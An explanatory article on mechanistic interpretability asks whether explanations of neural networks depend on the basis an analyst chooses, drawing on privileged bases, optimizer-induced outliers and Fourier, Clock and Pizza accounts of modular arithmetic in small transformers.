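# Does a mechanistic explanation of a neural network reflect the network or the basis the analyst chose?

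## What is a basis, and when does a network single one out?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the network performs well. Researchers then have to work out what those weights do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this work with behavioural testing, which looks only at a network's inputs and outputs.

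Every mechanistic explanation of a neural network needs a vocabulary. One researcher describes a network neuron by neuron, another as a sum of waves, and another as a mixture of entries from a learned dictionary. These descriptions can look completely different even when the network is the same, which raises the question of how much of an explanation comes from the network and how much from the vocabulary. The main mathematical concept behind this question is a basis.

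### The parts of a network

A neural network works through its input in steps called layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, and the next layer computes a new list from the old one. Most of this arithmetic is linear: each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. In between, the network applies a non-linear function to one number at a time. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative numbers to zero. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, the number that comes out of such a function. (Many recent language models use gated layers, which multiply that number by a second one.)

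Modern language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in the text. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which contain the neurons, work on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector for that word or fragment plus everything the earlier layers have added.

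A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour.

Researchers test such claims by changing values inside the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another and observe the effect on the output.

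### Changing the basis

A basis is a set of directions in which every activation vector can be written in exactly one way. In a layer with two activations, the vector h = (1, −1) is one unit forward along the first axis and one unit back along the second. Rotating every activation vector anticlockwise by 45 degrees turns h into (√2, 0), or about (1.41, 0). No information is lost, because rotating back by 45 degrees recovers (1, −1).

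Whether the network would notice such a rotation depends on what comes next. Suppose the next step is linear and computes three times the first number plus the second, so that its weights are (3, 1) and the result is 3 − 1 = 2. Rotate the weights by the same 45 degrees and they become (1.41, 2.83). Applied to the rotated vector, they give 1.41 × 1.41 + 2.83 × 0, which is again 2. This works for any rotation R and any two linear maps in a row. If W₁ produces the activation vector and W₂ takes it as input, then

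W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

for every input x. The rotated weights define a network with different internal numbers and exactly the same behaviour. Nothing in the behaviour could tell an analyst which of the two sets of coordinates is the right one, because there is no right one.

A ReLU removes this freedom, because rotating the activations before it and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. Applied directly, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither coordinate is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1). If it is rotated 45 degrees clockwise instead, it becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU sets to (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). The three results differ because the ReLU acted along different axes each time.

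So the non-linearity singles out the neuron basis. With ReLU, an engineer can reorder the neurons, or multiply one by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the network's output, but this isn't true of rotations in general. Researchers call a basis privileged when the network's operations treat it differently from its rotations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis, arguing that it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate means in any other basis.

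A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron responds to, but the answer may not be simple. Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. If so, the features cannot all line up with neurons, even in a privileged basis. Because of this possibility, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that look for a set of directions larger than the number of neurons.

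The same paper shows how easily a definition of a feature can assume a choice of basis. It starts with the broadest definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues were unhappy with this because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. But the second pair is the first pair in axes turned by 45 degrees (and stretched a little), so anyone who knows the values of one pair can work out the other. The intuition that the first pair is more real is already a claim that one basis is better than another, and it needs support beyond the algebra. They try to provide that support by defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

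Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but two linear maps can absorb any invertible change of coordinates between them in the same way, including one that stretches some axes more than others. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two directions agree, is 0.71 for the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Stretching the second axis tenfold turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10) and lowers their similarity to 0.10. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports the same effect in experiments on fairly small networks, where cosine similarities shift substantially while every prediction stays the same. When a network allows that much freedom, whether two concepts lie close together depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

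### The residual stream: no special basis by design

Each layer of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through one weight matrix and adds its output through another. Transformers also normalise the stream's vector to control its size, but the common method, RMSNorm, divides the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length, which rotation does not change. RMSNorm usually also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but an analyst can fold this into the next weight matrix. Applying the same rotation to every matrix that touches the stream, across all layers, therefore leaves the transformer's function unchanged, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains.

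On this reasoning, no coordinate of the stream should stand out. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a strong feature pointing in a random direction would typically have about 3% of its magnitude in each. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

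Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values contribute to the spread of a set of numbers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space closely follow a bell curve. In a 200-million-parameter model, the residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were specific to the original axes.

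Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Standard LayerNorm, another kind of normalisation, depends slightly on the coordinates, so they replaced it with a version that does not, but the outliers remained. They rotated all the weights of a trained model, and the loss (the model's prediction error) barely changed, which showed that the trained model did not depend on its original axes. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed, not in the stream itself. Elhage and colleagues strongly suspected the remaining candidate, the training algorithm Adam, but did not confirm that it was the cause.

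Adam adjusts each weight with its own step size, based on how large that weight's recent gradients have been (a gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights). This makes its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), Adam evens out the two entries to (1, 1), and turning back gives (1.41, 0), a step 41% longer. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, demonstrated this dependence inside attention heads, using pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by an internal rotation. The two models in each pair stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end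 of training the matrices that determine their attention patterns were 56% apart.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the suspicion about the outliers. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with two optimizers. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, although the second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. They also built a variant of Adam that keeps its records in a rotated basis. It removed the outliers without hurting performance, which suggests that a good model doesn't need them.

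Adam is one of several causes of outliers in larger models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared 1.4-billion-parameter models and found an excess kurtosis of 1,818 with Adam. It was still 361 when they replaced Adam everywhere with Muon, a method that does not scale weights one by one. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave the normalisation a single shared scale and added a matrix to spread out the word embeddings, the vectors that the stream starts with. A model they trained this way on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers throughout.

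This evidence shows that training can single out a basis that the architecture does not, but not that the basis is meaningful. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input, and they suspect that these values are artefacts of the optimiser that correspond to no meaningful feature.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for something closer to meaning. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models and asked whether individual coordinates in one model behave like individual coordinates in another. For each coordinate of the target model they picked the best-correlated coordinate of the source model, then measured the correlation on sentences held back from the matching. With the original axes the average was 0.27, and with randomly rotated axes 0.25. The gap is tiny,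 but it had the same sign in every pair of models. Rotations chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes. The effect also seems to come mainly from training: across five sizes of the Pythia model family the average gap was 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", which is fair if "partially" is taken to mean "slightly". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine Pythia models that differ only in their random starting point, and concludes that their residual-stream bases are, to a first approximation, random rotations of one another. The two findings can both be right, since a first approximation allows for a difference of 0.02. For someone studying the residual stream, its coordinates are therefore slightly better than arbitrary directions, but a poor guide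 to where the features are.

### Three ways in which descriptions differ

If two researchers describe the same network differently, they may or may not be disagreeing.

Two descriptions may be intertranslatable, meaning that an invertible map converts each into the other and they agree on every input and intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of explanation at several levels, uses rotation as its example and treats the original and rotated descriptions as equivalent accounts of the same causal set-up. The condition about interventions is easy to overlook, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a change of coordinates requires translating the states, the mechanisms and the interventions.

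In the two-number layer, ablating the first coordinate is a different experiment in each basis. In the original basis, setting the first coordinate of (1, −1) to zero gives (0, −1). In the rotated basis, the same vector is (1.41, 0), and setting its first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0). To repeat the original experiment in the rotated basis, an analyst has to change both coordinates, to (0.71, −0.71). Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give the general procedure: apply an invertible function (an "alignment map"), change the chosen coordinates, and apply the inverse.

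Descriptions can also differ in their level of detail. Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. "It returns the larger number" is true. "It computes ReLU(a − b) and then adds b" may also be true, and gives more detail. The second statement can't be recovered from the first, so they aren't translations of each other, but they don't conflict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) separates two operations. An analyst first replaces the network's variables with a different but causally equivalent set, and then groups those into coarser variables. In practice, researchers often use whichever level their method happened to work at, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise treating the level as a hypothesis.

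In the remaining case, the descriptions are incompatible because they give different algorithms or locations for the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Suppose a second analyst says that the network computes |a − b|, adds it to a + b and halves the total. That formula also returns the larger number for every input, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot separate the two accounts.

Patching can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose both analysts identify the same internal value as their intermediate result, and we run the network on (5, 3) but copy in that value from a run on (3, 5). On the first account, the copied value is 0, because ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, and the output should drop to 3 + 0 = 3. On the second account, the distance is 2 in both runs, so the output should stay at 5. At most one of the analysts is right, and the output does not depend on which notation either of them prefers.

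Of these differences, only incompatibility would make an explanation depend on the analyst in a damaging way, and then only if both accounts passed every available test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that analysts can't distinguish through any available interaction with the model. Choosing among these hypotheses is a matter of notation if they all translate into one another, but if some are rival algorithms, the analyst's preference decides which one gets published, because the available evidence can't.

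A harmless choice of basis can become harmful when the analyst simplifies. Complete descriptions of a network's activations in different bases can be converted into each other, but researchers rarely report complete descriptions. They keep the few largest components and drop the rest, and the shortened descriptions can't be converted in the same way. For example, the vector (1, −1) has two equally large components in its original basis but only one nonzero component in a basis rotated by 45 degrees. Keeping a single component loses nothing in the rotated basis but loses half of the vector's squared length in the original one.

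## Is the Fourier account of modular addition in the network or in the Fourier transform?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the best-known explanations of a trained network. The researchers trained a small transformer to do modular addition and concluded that it does so with sines and cosines. They found these waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves, so the waves might come from the transform rather than the network.

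The task was to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network received each number as a separate "one-hot" list of 113 entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes just before 7. The network had one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons.

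Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised them within about 1,400 passes through the data but failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and they examined the network's internal workings to explain it.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm they proposed places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With modulus 7 and a single frequency, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/7, and the network holds the cosine and sine of that angle. For a = 3 these are about −0.90 and 0.43. For b = 5 they are about −0.22 and −0.97. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

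cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The results are about 0.62 and 0.78, the cosine and sine of 2π/7. That angle represents 1, which is the correct answer because 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/7) and picks the one with the highest score. The score is 1 at c = 1, about 0.62 at c = 0 and c = 2, −0.22 at c = 3 and c = 6, and −0.90 at c = 4 and c = 5.

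A frequency of k multiplies every angle by k, so the numbers go around the circle k times. One frequency is enough for modulus 7, but with modulus 113 some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

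### What the transform guarantees

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a function on n equally spaced points exactly as a sum of waves. A function on seven points consists of seven numbers, and the transform replaces them with seven others: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine coefficient for each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Higher frequencies repeat these. This works for any seven numbers, including random ones. With 113 points there are 56 frequencies, and a perfect fit that uses all of them would exist for any function, so it is not evidence about the network.

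But the transform does not guarantee that a few frequencies will be enough. A function that is 1 at one point and 0 at the other six has the same energy, or squared size, at all three frequencies. A neuron that has memorised one sum can look like this. Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a single ReLU neuron trained on modular addition can end up responding to just one pair of inputs, with its weights spread equally over every frequency. This happens with positive probability from a random start, so training doesn't force a lone neuron to pick a frequency.

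In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, had noticeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The researchers also multiplied together the matrices that lead from the neurons to the output scores. The five frequencies reproduced the product with an error under 0.55% of its size. In a random matrix of the same shape, any five frequencies would leave an error of about 95%.

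These measurements don't depend on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. The size of the embedding at each frequency is a sum of squares over all 128 coordinates, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change that sum. The analyst does choose the order in which the numbers go around the circle, which will matter for multiplication.

The neurons provide separate evidence. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a basis fixed by the network. The Fourier transform of the inputs is defined independently of that basis, so there was no mathematical reason for individual neurons to match single frequencies. When these neurons were grouped by frequency, each group's weights to the output scores also contained only that group's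 frequency.

The Fourier transform does not show a few dominant frequencies in every network that learns modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The dropout networks also learned to add, but their embeddings were less sparse. On the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate, the embeddings scored between 0.55 and 0.80 with weight decay but only 0.19 to 0.26 with dropout.

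### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network and measured its loss. A network that gave each of the 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
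| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that feed the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other frequencies did not raise it. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each had three or four key frequencies, and the set differed between networks. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11.

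A network with a different mechanism, such as a lookup table, would not behave this way. If the table gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, its scores are spread evenly over all 56 frequencies. Removing five of them leaves the right answer with a score of 0.91 and no wrong answer above 0.09, so the table still works. Keeping only those five shrinks the right answer's lead to less than a tenth of its original size and makes the loss much worse. The trained network did the opposite in both cases.

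The evidence is weaker for how the network gets from a and b to waves in a + b. If a network's scores depend only on the sum, their Fourier expansion can contain only waves in the sum, so finding such waves near the output mostly shows that the network adds correctly. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of online notes on the paper, makes a similar point and questions whether the analysis shows that the network uses the trigonometric identities. Nanda and colleagues do give some evidence for this step by showing that two of the four attention heads approximately multiply waves of one frequency. But this step is still the part of the account most open to rival explanations, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that solve the same task with a different algorithm.

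### Why addition favours waves

There is a mathematical reason to expect waves here. The input 3 is a spike at position 3, the input 5 is a spike at position 5, and with modulus 7 the right output is a spike at position 1. The operation that combines two spikes into one at the sum of their positions is called convolution:

(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(s) g(t − s)

with positions counted modulo 7. In most bases, every coefficient of the output depends on a mixture of the input coefficients. In the Fourier basis, the output coefficient at each frequency is simply the product of the two input coefficients at that frequency. (This is neatest with complex numbers, which combine each cosine and sine into one coefficient.) It is essentially the only basis that does this for every convolution, because a wave keeps its frequency when it shifts around the circle. The symmetry of the task therefore suggests the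 Fourier basis before anyone looks inside the network.

Ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is also a convolution, so if convolution were enough to make a network use waves, networks trained on ordinary addition should use them too. But those networks have an easier option: they can turn each symbol back into a magnitude and add the two magnitudes. Treating ordinary addition as modular addition with a modulus too large to reach supports this objection, because it implies that the wrap-around matters and that convolution alone doesn't determine the method.

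Pretrained language models have Fourier patterns in their number embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch on addition. When numbers were split into several tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appeared. When a whole number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the representation depended on the optimiser. So the convolution argument explains why waves are convenient, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

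Other researchers have tried to fill that gap by analysing training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how several frequencies grow and compete inside each neuron, and how the random starting weights determine which one dominates. That would explain why each of Nanda and colleagues' networks ended up with its own set of frequencies. However, the paper writes the weights in the Fourier basis from the start, so it can't explain why that basis is the right one.

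Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They start from how often each second number and answer occur together in the training data for a given first number. While the weights are small, these statistics largely determine the direction of training. For modular addition, the statistics for each first number form a matrix that shifts every position around the circle by that number. All these matrices share one set of eigenvectors (vectors that a matrix only rescales), which are the Fourier waves. In that basis, the training equations separate, and each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

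Wang and colleagues tested this by training a network with 50 neurons on the full addition table for modulus 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those settled on the one that the simplified equations predicted. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

They also applied the method to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. For XOR, the shared eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before scaling, rather than Fourier waves on a circle. When they trained a network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, growing neurons concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. This is better evidence than another fit to addition, because they derived the basis from the task before looking at the weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats XOR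 and modular addition as two cases of a single general problem.

None of this determines how many frequencies the whole network uses. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that, in networks that make the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one as large as possible for their weight size, each neuron uses one frequency and the network as a whole uses all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention do use every frequency, but one-layer transformers use far fewer. Whether the whole network uses only a few frequencies therefore depends on the architecture and training run, while one frequency per neuron is the more general pattern.

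### Multiplication: the same waves in a different order

Multiplication shows what can go wrong when an analyst uses the Fourier transform without considering the order of the numbers. With modulus 7, the powers of 3 run through every nonzero number: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then back to 1. Adding the exponents of two numbers modulo 6 therefore gives the exponent of their product. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. The exponents add up to 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the product is 3¹ = 3. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

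A network can therefore multiply by rotation if it places the numbers around the circle in this order. One wave along the circle looks like this:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the usual order, from 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which no longer form a smooth wave. The corresponding sine is scrambled too. If the analyst puts 0 back in its place with a value of zero and applies the 7-point transform, the combined energy of the cosine and sine is exactly equal at all three frequencies. A single spike also has equal energy at all three, so a perfectly regular embedding can look like memorisation when it is analysed in the wrong order.

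Something close to this happened with real networks. Researchers had reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's Gini coefficient was 0.07, no frequency stood out, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers as powers of 3, the coefficient rose to 0.58, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons passed that threshold. The network learned this mechanism from about 80% of the random starts Nguyen tried.

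Both spectra are correct, and each can be converted into the other. They support different conclusions only because researchers interpret a short list of frequencies as a simple algorithm and a long list as a complicated one. Nguyen's evidence for the simple algorithm is still weaker than the evidence for addition, because it consists of these patterns and doesn't include ablations of the frequencies.

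The powers of 3 come from the multiplication table, and the analyst can write them down before training the network, so Nguyen did not need to search for an order that gave a nice picture. An analyst who could pick any order could make almost any list look smooth by sorting its values. Using another number whose powers cover the whole set would only renumber the frequencies. With modulus 7, the only alternative is 5, whose powers go around the same circle backwards.

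### Waves in the training updates

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) looked for waves in the changes that training makes to the weights. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. For each set of 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights, Xu extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the change, without using a Fourier transform. Xu then nudged the trained network's weights along each direction, recorded how strongly the internal activations changed for every pair (a, b), averaged these changes over all pairs with the same answer, and took a Fourier transform of the averages.

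For addition, the three leading directions all peaked at frequency 25 or 26. The strongest had 40% of its power at its peak and 60% elsewhere, while an even spread would put 2% at each frequency. For multiplication, the share of the leading direction's power at its peak rose from 5% to 32% when Xu grouped the pairs by exponents, and all three directions then peaked at frequency 29. As a control, Xu applied the exponent order to the addition network. Concentration fell to 0.2 to 0.3 times its earlier value, so reordering doesn't produce peaks by itself.

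The results for subtraction were much less clear. The three leading directions peaked at three different frequencies and were no more concentrated than the less important directions. Xu reports this as a negative result. It is awkward for the symmetry argument because the same basis ought to suit both tasks. Subtracting b is the same as adding −b, and at every frequency −b has the same cosine as b and the opposite sine. Xu's data don't show whether subtraction networks learn in a less orderly way or the measurement misses the order that is there.

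For a² + b², Xu tried five Fourier bases and found no dominant frequency in any of them. Since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, Xu also tried products of addition waves and multiplication waves. Adding these raised the share of variation in the updates that was explained from 4% to 16%. In all these experiments, Xu could use the known algebra of the task to choose which bases to try, but Xu points out that for language nobody knows the right basis in advance.

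## When researchers report different algorithms for the same task, do the accounts conflict?

In all the rival accounts of modular addition, the network places the numbers on circles and uses a few key frequencies. The accounts differ on what the network does with two points on a circle to turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had their weakest evidence for this step.

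### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "Clock". The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles. If θa is the angle of a on one of the circles, the Clock's score for a candidate answer c is cos(θa + θb − θc).

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

½(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb) = cos((θa − θb)/2) · (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2))

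The average lies at half the sum of the two angles, or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos((θa − θb)/2)|. On a clock face (modulus 12, 30 degrees per hour), 2 and 3 sit at 60 and 90 degrees, and their average lies at 75 degrees, 0.97 from the centre. The numbers 11 and 6, which also add up to 5 modulo 12, sit at 330 and 180 degrees, and their average lies at 255 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. Both averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. Every sum has its own line, and these lines divide the disc into slices.

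Doubling the angle gives the answer. Twice 75 is 150 degrees, which is 5 o'clock, and twice 255 is 510, which is 150 again after a full turn. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The score for c is then

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| · cos(θa + θb − θc).

The first factor makes the algorithm unreliable for some pairs of inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, each with different weak pairs.

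Researchers can also use the factor to tell the algorithms apart, because the Pizza's scores should depend on a − b and the Clock's should not. The researchers trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary trainable attention and the other with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. For each, they calculated "distance irrelevance", which is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for constant attention, so a − b explained most of the variation, and 0.85 for trainable attention.

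A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. If a network uses only the average of the embeddings, the responses are identical and the measure is 1, while multiplication makes them differ. The measure was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with trainable attention. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula.

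The Clock and the Pizza can't both describe the same step in one network. The Clock represents 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 by the same point, while the Pizza represents them by two different points, so no invertible map connects their intermediate results. But the original accounts described different networks, so both could be right. When the researchers blended the two kinds of attention, more trainable attention favoured the Clock and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

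### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

The researchers also proved that any symmetric combination of the four coordinates contains the factor cos((θa − θb)/2). A dependence on a − b therefore suggests that a network adds its two points, but does not indicate what it does next. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines that next step in a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons.

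Each neuron worked mainly at one frequency. It had an input phase, which sets where its wave peaks, and an output phase, which does the same for its effect on the scores. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum over the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all phases φ:

∫ ReLU[cos((θa + θb)/2 + φ)] · cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θa + θb − θc)

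Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method for estimating an area. The error was 3% to 5% at the network's four frequencies. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The error was below 10% for 82% of the 358 key frequencies in those 100 networks.

The integral and Pizza accounts differ in level of detail. In the Pizza account, the hidden layer doubles the angle, and the integral account explains how the individual neurons do this.

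One of Yip and colleagues' results looks like a conflict. Over all the scores of this supposed Pizza network, the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). They resolved this by splitting the ReLU into two parts, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the scores produced by the absolute value alone, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

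The difference comes mainly from a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(θa − θb) · cos(θa + θb − θc).

This term raises the correct answer's score most when the two points are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak. With both terms, the scores depend much less on a − b, as the Clock predicts, even though this network has no trainable attention to do the multiplying. *The Clock and the Pizza* had reported these doubled circles but judged that they contributed little to the final predictions. The formula that best fits a network's output can therefore misdescribe its mechanism.

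### A more abstract account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents Clock and Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Here one coset is 3, 10, 17 and so on, the other is 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the answer is the only number in both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but a prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no such factors.

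The researchers therefore loosened the definition. In a wave of frequency f, the numbers closest to a peak are usually not neighbours in the ordinary sense. They are d apart, where d is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by f modulo n (if f shares a factor with n, the analyst divides both by it first). With modulus 7 and f = 2, d is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8. A wave of this frequency that peaks at 0 is positive at 0 and one step of 4 in either direction, at 4 and 3, and negative everywhere else. An approximate coset is a run of such steps:

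{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

In the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to an approximate coset, and combining several frequencies leaves only one possible answer.

The paper also estimates how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network has m randomly chosen frequencies and each contributes a wave of height 1, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

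m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five. A modulus of one million would need only 12. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which slightly overstates the gap between right and wrong answers, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee. But the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand.

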